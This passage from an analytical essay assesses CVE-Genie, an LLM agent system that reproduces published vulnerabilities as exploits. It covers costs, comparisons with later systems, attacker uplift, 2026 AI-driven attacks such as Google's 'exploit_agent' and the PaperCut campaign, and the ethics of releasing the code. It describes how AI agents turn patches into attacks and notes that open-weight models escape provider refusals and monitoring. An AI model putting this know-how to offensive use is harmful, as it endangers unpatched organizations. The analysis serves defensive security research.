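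The total then depends on the number of runs. The researchers needed 1,667 runs if all 428 successes came in the first round, and 2,523 if all came in the third. At $2.77 per run, the total is about $4,600 to $7,000, or $11 to $16 per success. It is probably nearer the lower end, because only the first round included the easy cases. The researchers have published logs of their experiments, and CVE-Genie records the cost of each run, so adding up those costs should give the actual total.

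Even $16 is far less than the cost of the nearly ten hours that Mu and colleagues' analysts spent per vulnerability. But the estimate covers only model fees, not the work of building CVE-Genie or checking its results.

### How later systems compare

Several systems from 2026 have better reported figures, but none of those figures measures quite the same thing as CVE-Genie's. *CVE-Factory* describes a system with a verified success rate of 66.2%. That system turns CVEs into exercises for training AI agents, which need a different format from CVE-Genie's output. It also used a different selection of CVEs, which can change the success rate a great deal, as the gap between libraries and desktop applications shows. NICE, the single-agent system from June 2026, costs $0.73 on average, about a quarter of CVE-Genie's $2.77, but model prices and the difficulty of the CVEs affect such averages as much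 as the system's design does.

FORGE, also from June 2026, is the closest comparison because it used 603 CVEs from CVE-Genie's set. It succeeded on 67.8% of them at $1.50 each. However, its targets were small generated applications, not the original projects. If such an application doesn't contain the original project's code, CVE-Genie's critic agents would reject it as a mock-up. FORGE also counts any evidence of exploitation as a success and relies mainly on an LLM to judge it.

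FORGE succeeded on 182 of the 287 CVEs that CVE-Genie had failed to reproduce (63%). If those 287 were all of CVE-Genie's failures among the 603, FORGE succeeded on about 227 of the other 316 (72%). In that case, the CVEs that CVE-Genie could not reproduce were only slightly harder for FORGE than the rest, which suggests that much of their difficulty lay in getting the original software to run.

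## What the results say about help to attackers

Anyone with a copy of CVE-Genie, including an attacker, can run it on a newly published flaw. Security researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than with the tools and information otherwise available. Ullah and colleagues did not measure uplift. They did not compare groups of people attempting the same CVEs with and without the system, and they did not test it on targets outside their own virtual machines.

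How much CVE-Genie helps attackers depends on what they could do without it. An expert working by hand might save a day on a single flaw. A novice might gain much more by getting an exploit they could never have written. Someone who already uses a current general-purpose coding agent might gain almost nothing, because single-agent systems such as NICE now reproduce CVEs too. CVE-Genie's results are therefore better evidence of what language models can add than of what this one program adds.

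### From a proof of concept to a break-in

An attacker who has a PoC still has most of the attack ahead of them.

| Stage | What the attacker has to do | Help from CVE-Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a PoC | Work out from a patch or advisory what triggers the flaw | Large |
| Finding targets | Identify reachable machines that run the flawed version | None |
| Delivery | Make the exploit work against someone else's settings, accounts and network | Small: a test copy to practise on |
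| Gaining control | Turn a crash or a single forbidden action into access, often by chaining several flaws | None |
| Evading defenses | Get past filters, monitoring and the people who respond to alarms | None |
| Persistence and profit | Keep the access, reach other machines, steal data or demand money | None |

The lunary exploit, for example, worked because the verifier supplied a valid dataset ID. A real attacker would first have to learn such an ID, and could then only delete that dataset. The sqlparse exploit raises an error in a Python program, and many web services would catch that error and lose only one request.

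Most of the flaws that CVE-Genie reproduced offer no direct way into a server. Of the 25 most common weakness classes in the breakdown by Ullah and colleagues, three typically let an attacker run their own code on the machine: command injection, code injection and unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds stored objects from untrusted data. These three account for 19 of the 295 successes in the breakdown, compared with 116 for XSS and three denial-of-service classes. Some of the remaining classes, such as SQL injection and authentication bypass, can also lead to a break-in, so 19 is a minimum count of the reproduced flaws that could let an attacker in.

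However, CVE-Genie reproduced 19 of the 43 flaws in the three classes that let an attacker run code, including 10 of the 20 that came without a PoC. The conference paper emphasizes that success on command injection falls to 0% without a PoC, but that figure is based on only two CVEs.

### How much the savings are worth

Each vulnerability that CVE-Genie reproduces costs perhaps $11 to $16 in model fees, including failed attempts, which a criminal group could easily afford. By comparison, Mu and colleagues' analysts spent nearly ten hours of skilled work per flaw.

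The comparison with Mu's analysts probably exaggerates the saving, because they worked only on memory errors, which make up about 3% of CVE-Genie's set. Attackers can also avoid ten hours of analysis by downloading a public PoC or using Metasploit, a well-known collection of ready-made exploits. If a good exploit is already public, CVE-Genie can do little more than confirm that it works.

Confirming that an exploit works has some value, because many public exploits don't. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of October 21, 2026, when vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used for many websites. Most of them didn't work and were probably written by AI. A system that rebuilds the vulnerable software and tests each script can pick out the few that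 work. But an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can try the scripts on real targets instead.

Cheap retries also help attackers. Repeated runs more than doubled the number of successes in the pilot. Researchers building a dataset care about the average success rate, but an attacker can abandon failures and needs only one useful flaw in widely used software. The attacker would also start with far fewer than 841 CVEs.

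The successes without a PoC, about 46% of the total, are the best evidence of uplift in the data, because the advisory had no script to copy. But they don't show that attackers had no alternative, because Ullah and colleagues classified each CVE by its advisory, and a PoC may exist elsewhere on the web. The agents usually also had the patch, which sometimes includes a test that is almost a PoC. Attackers can read the patches of open-source projects too, so CVE-Genie's advantage here is that it is faster and requires less skill.

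Making a PoC easier to produce matters less if every later stage of an attack still needs an expert. Someone who can't write a PoC probably can't evade a company's monitoring either. Novices could therefore gain little until other tools automate the rest of the attack.

### Whether hard targets are safe

CVE-Genie's low success rates for use-after-free errors and desktop applications are weak evidence that the more difficult targets remain safe. The set had only ten use-after-free errors, so the 95% interval for CVE-Genie's success rate on them runs from about 7% to 65%, and none of the ten had a PoC.

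Desktop programs often need a graphical interface, which CVE-Genie's agents can't operate. A human attacker could install the program by hand and leave only the exploit to the agents, so the low success rate for desktop programs reflects both the demand for full automation and the difficulty of the flaws. That rate is also a poor guide to how the agents would do against servers, which attackers can reach over the internet without waiting for a victim to open a file. CVE-Genie did considerably better on web applications.

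The models have also improved since these experiments. The vendor Anyday claims a median cost of $25.42 per exploit for flaws in browsers and operating-system kernels, which are among the hardest targets. The company's own figure is weak evidence, but o3's results from 2025 are no longer a good guide to the limits of what attackers can do.

### The gap between a patch and its installation

A public fix, which every flaw in CVE-Genie's set had, protects a machine only once someone installs it.

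Suppose attackers used to need ten days after a patch to write an exploit, and AI cuts this to one day. A company that installs patches after seven days used to be safe, and is now exposed for six days. A company that waits a year was exposed for 355 days and is now exposed for 364. Faster exploit writing therefore does the most additional harm to fairly careful organizations that used to be safe, because the slowest ones were already easy targets.

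The example assumes that somebody would have written the exploit eventually. For thousands of flaws in minor projects, nobody would have spent ten hours writing one. At a few dollars each, some of those exploits become worth producing, and then even the organizations slowest to patch lose the protection they had from running obscure software.

Attackers also may not have to wait for the CVE entry. CVE-Genie needs a CVE identifier to start, but an attacker can watch changes to the source code instead. For the idna flaw, that would have given them a head start of about three months.

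Defenders can use the same exploits to check whether their own installations are affected, confirm that an update works, and write rules that detect the attack. How much this helps depends on what was delaying the patch. A PoC is useful to a company that can't tell which of several hundred updates is urgent, but it does little for a hospital that can't restart a critical system until next month. Automatic updates would do more to shorten the delay between a patch's release and its installation.

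### Attacks that used AI in 2026

The clearest real-world case comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16. Google's researchers found a system of several AI agents, which they named "exploit_agent". According to Otto, it continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch, infers the flaw the patch fixes, drafts an exploit and runs it without human approval. Google believes this was the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish.

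The first half of that process resembles CVE-Genie's use of patch commits, although Otto does not connect the two systems. The second half covers stages that CVE-Genie leaves out. The investigators also found scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

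This is strong evidence that attackers can turn patches into attacks automatically, but much weaker evidence about how often it works, because Otto gives no success rate or number of victims. People still set the system up, since a configuration file includes instructions on where to enter the access keys for the AI models. The tools were noisy and left plenty of traces for investigators, so the operators apparently gave up stealth for speed. That is a reasonable choice against ordinary websites but a poor one against an organization with good monitoring.

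Another group used AI for the stage that CVE-Genie automates. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model to analyze vulnerabilities and validate PoCs. Google judged that the resulting arsenal of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes the same activity as testing "thousands of exploits". One exploit may take many prompts, so if SiliconANGLE's version is right, the number of exploits could be far smaller. Either way, a state-backed group considered this work worth automating, which supports the claim that cheaper validation helps skilled attackers.

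The campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, shows how fast AI agents can handle the later stages of an attack. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, reports in *Agents Gone Wild* that the campaign hit 440 servers in 48 countries and, at one point, 11 organizations in 26 seconds. Markovic (2026) puts the total at 395 organizations (*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*).

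The campaign may not be evidence about published flaws, however. *Hackers Use Hundreds of AI Agents to Exploit PaperCut Zero-Days* (Ahmed, 2026) describes both flaws as zero-days, meaning attackers used them before the vendor had a fix. If so, there was no patch to study and no CVE entry to reproduce. The case still weakens the argument that a cheap PoC is harmless because the rest of the attack needs scarce human labor.

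Broader statistics have the same limitation. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Tools that reproduce published flaws can't explain this rise, because zero-days are unpublished when attackers first exploit them. AI may well have contributed in other ways, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

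However, the security company VulnCheck reported in July 2026 that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the vulnerabilities that AI had discovered. Finding a flaw evidently doesn't always lead to an attack, and writing a PoC may not either. But VulnCheck's figure covers flaws that AI found, not published flaws for which AI wrote the exploit. An attacker who starts from published flaws can pick those in popular software, so the share that leads to attacks could be much higher.

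### Closed and open models

CVE-Genie runs on OpenAI's models. A company that hosts its own models can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Ullah and colleagues write that open models "currently do not perform well" at reproducing vulnerabilities, which would mean that attackers have to depend on a company that can cut them off.

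This statement is broader than the experiments behind it. The researchers found Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 unreliable as the agent that installs the software, so they never tried any open model as the agent that writes the exploit. An attacker who installs the software by hand, or already has a target, doesn't need a model that can do the installation.

The finding is also dated. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how far open models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If the lag was similar when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, open models reached o3's level by about the end of that year. They may still need a better installation agent or more attempts to match CVE-Genie's results, but dependence on closed models offers only temporary protection. The attackers in Google's November report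 already combined leading models with ones they hosted themselves.

### The decision to release the code and exploits

Ullah and colleagues have published CVE-Genie's source code, the exploit and verifier scripts for all the reproduced CVEs, and the full logs of the agents' work. They argue that this is safe because every CVE they studied has a public patch. In the preprint, they acknowledge that attackers could also use CVE-Genie, but say they want to "level the playing field" for defenders. They cite the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computer research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. Under its principle of beneficence, researchers should weigh the likely benefits of their work against the likely harms. Ullah and colleagues judge that the benefits of their own work are greater.

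According to the preprint, developers can use the exploits to test whether a patch works, and defenders can turn them into detection rules. Researchers can test flaw-finding tools on vulnerabilities known to be real, or check whether AI-written code repeats an old mistake. Some of the listed uses would help attackers just as much, such as combining exploits for individual flaws into chains, which the preprint recommends for studying multi-stage attacks.

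Ullah and colleagues go too far in the conference version when they write that "neither our exploits nor our released artifacts aid attacks against unpatched systems". This is true of the exploits if "unpatched systems" means software for which no fix exists. But the term ordinarily means machines whose owners haven't installed the fix, and the claim is then false, because those are the machines on which the exploits work.

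Even so, the exploit scripts probably add little risk. The newest CVEs in the set had been public for at least three months when the preprint appeared in September 2025, and for about a year and a half by the conference in November 2026. More than half of all the CVEs in the set already had a PoC in the advisory. Many of the scripts only crash or slow down a program, and attackers would still have to adapt the others to real targets.

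Despite the restriction to patched flaws, anyone with the source code can run CVE-Genie on a CVE published that morning, before most administrators have read the advisory, or on one that has no patch yet. The description alone is sometimes enough to reproduce an easy flaw. Withholding the code would have slowed some people down in 2025, but by late 2026 it would make little difference to a capable attacker, who could build something similar around a stronger model.

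Ullah and colleagues released the logs partly so that others could train open models to reproduce CVEs, which would make research cheaper and less dependent on a few companies. A model trained this way would also be better at writing exploits for anyone who downloads it, with no provider to refuse the request. The preprint's ethics statement discusses the exploit data and the source code but not this use of the logs, which deserved more attention. Sharing the logs only with researchers who apply for access would have kept much of the benefit but made the work harder for outsiders to check.
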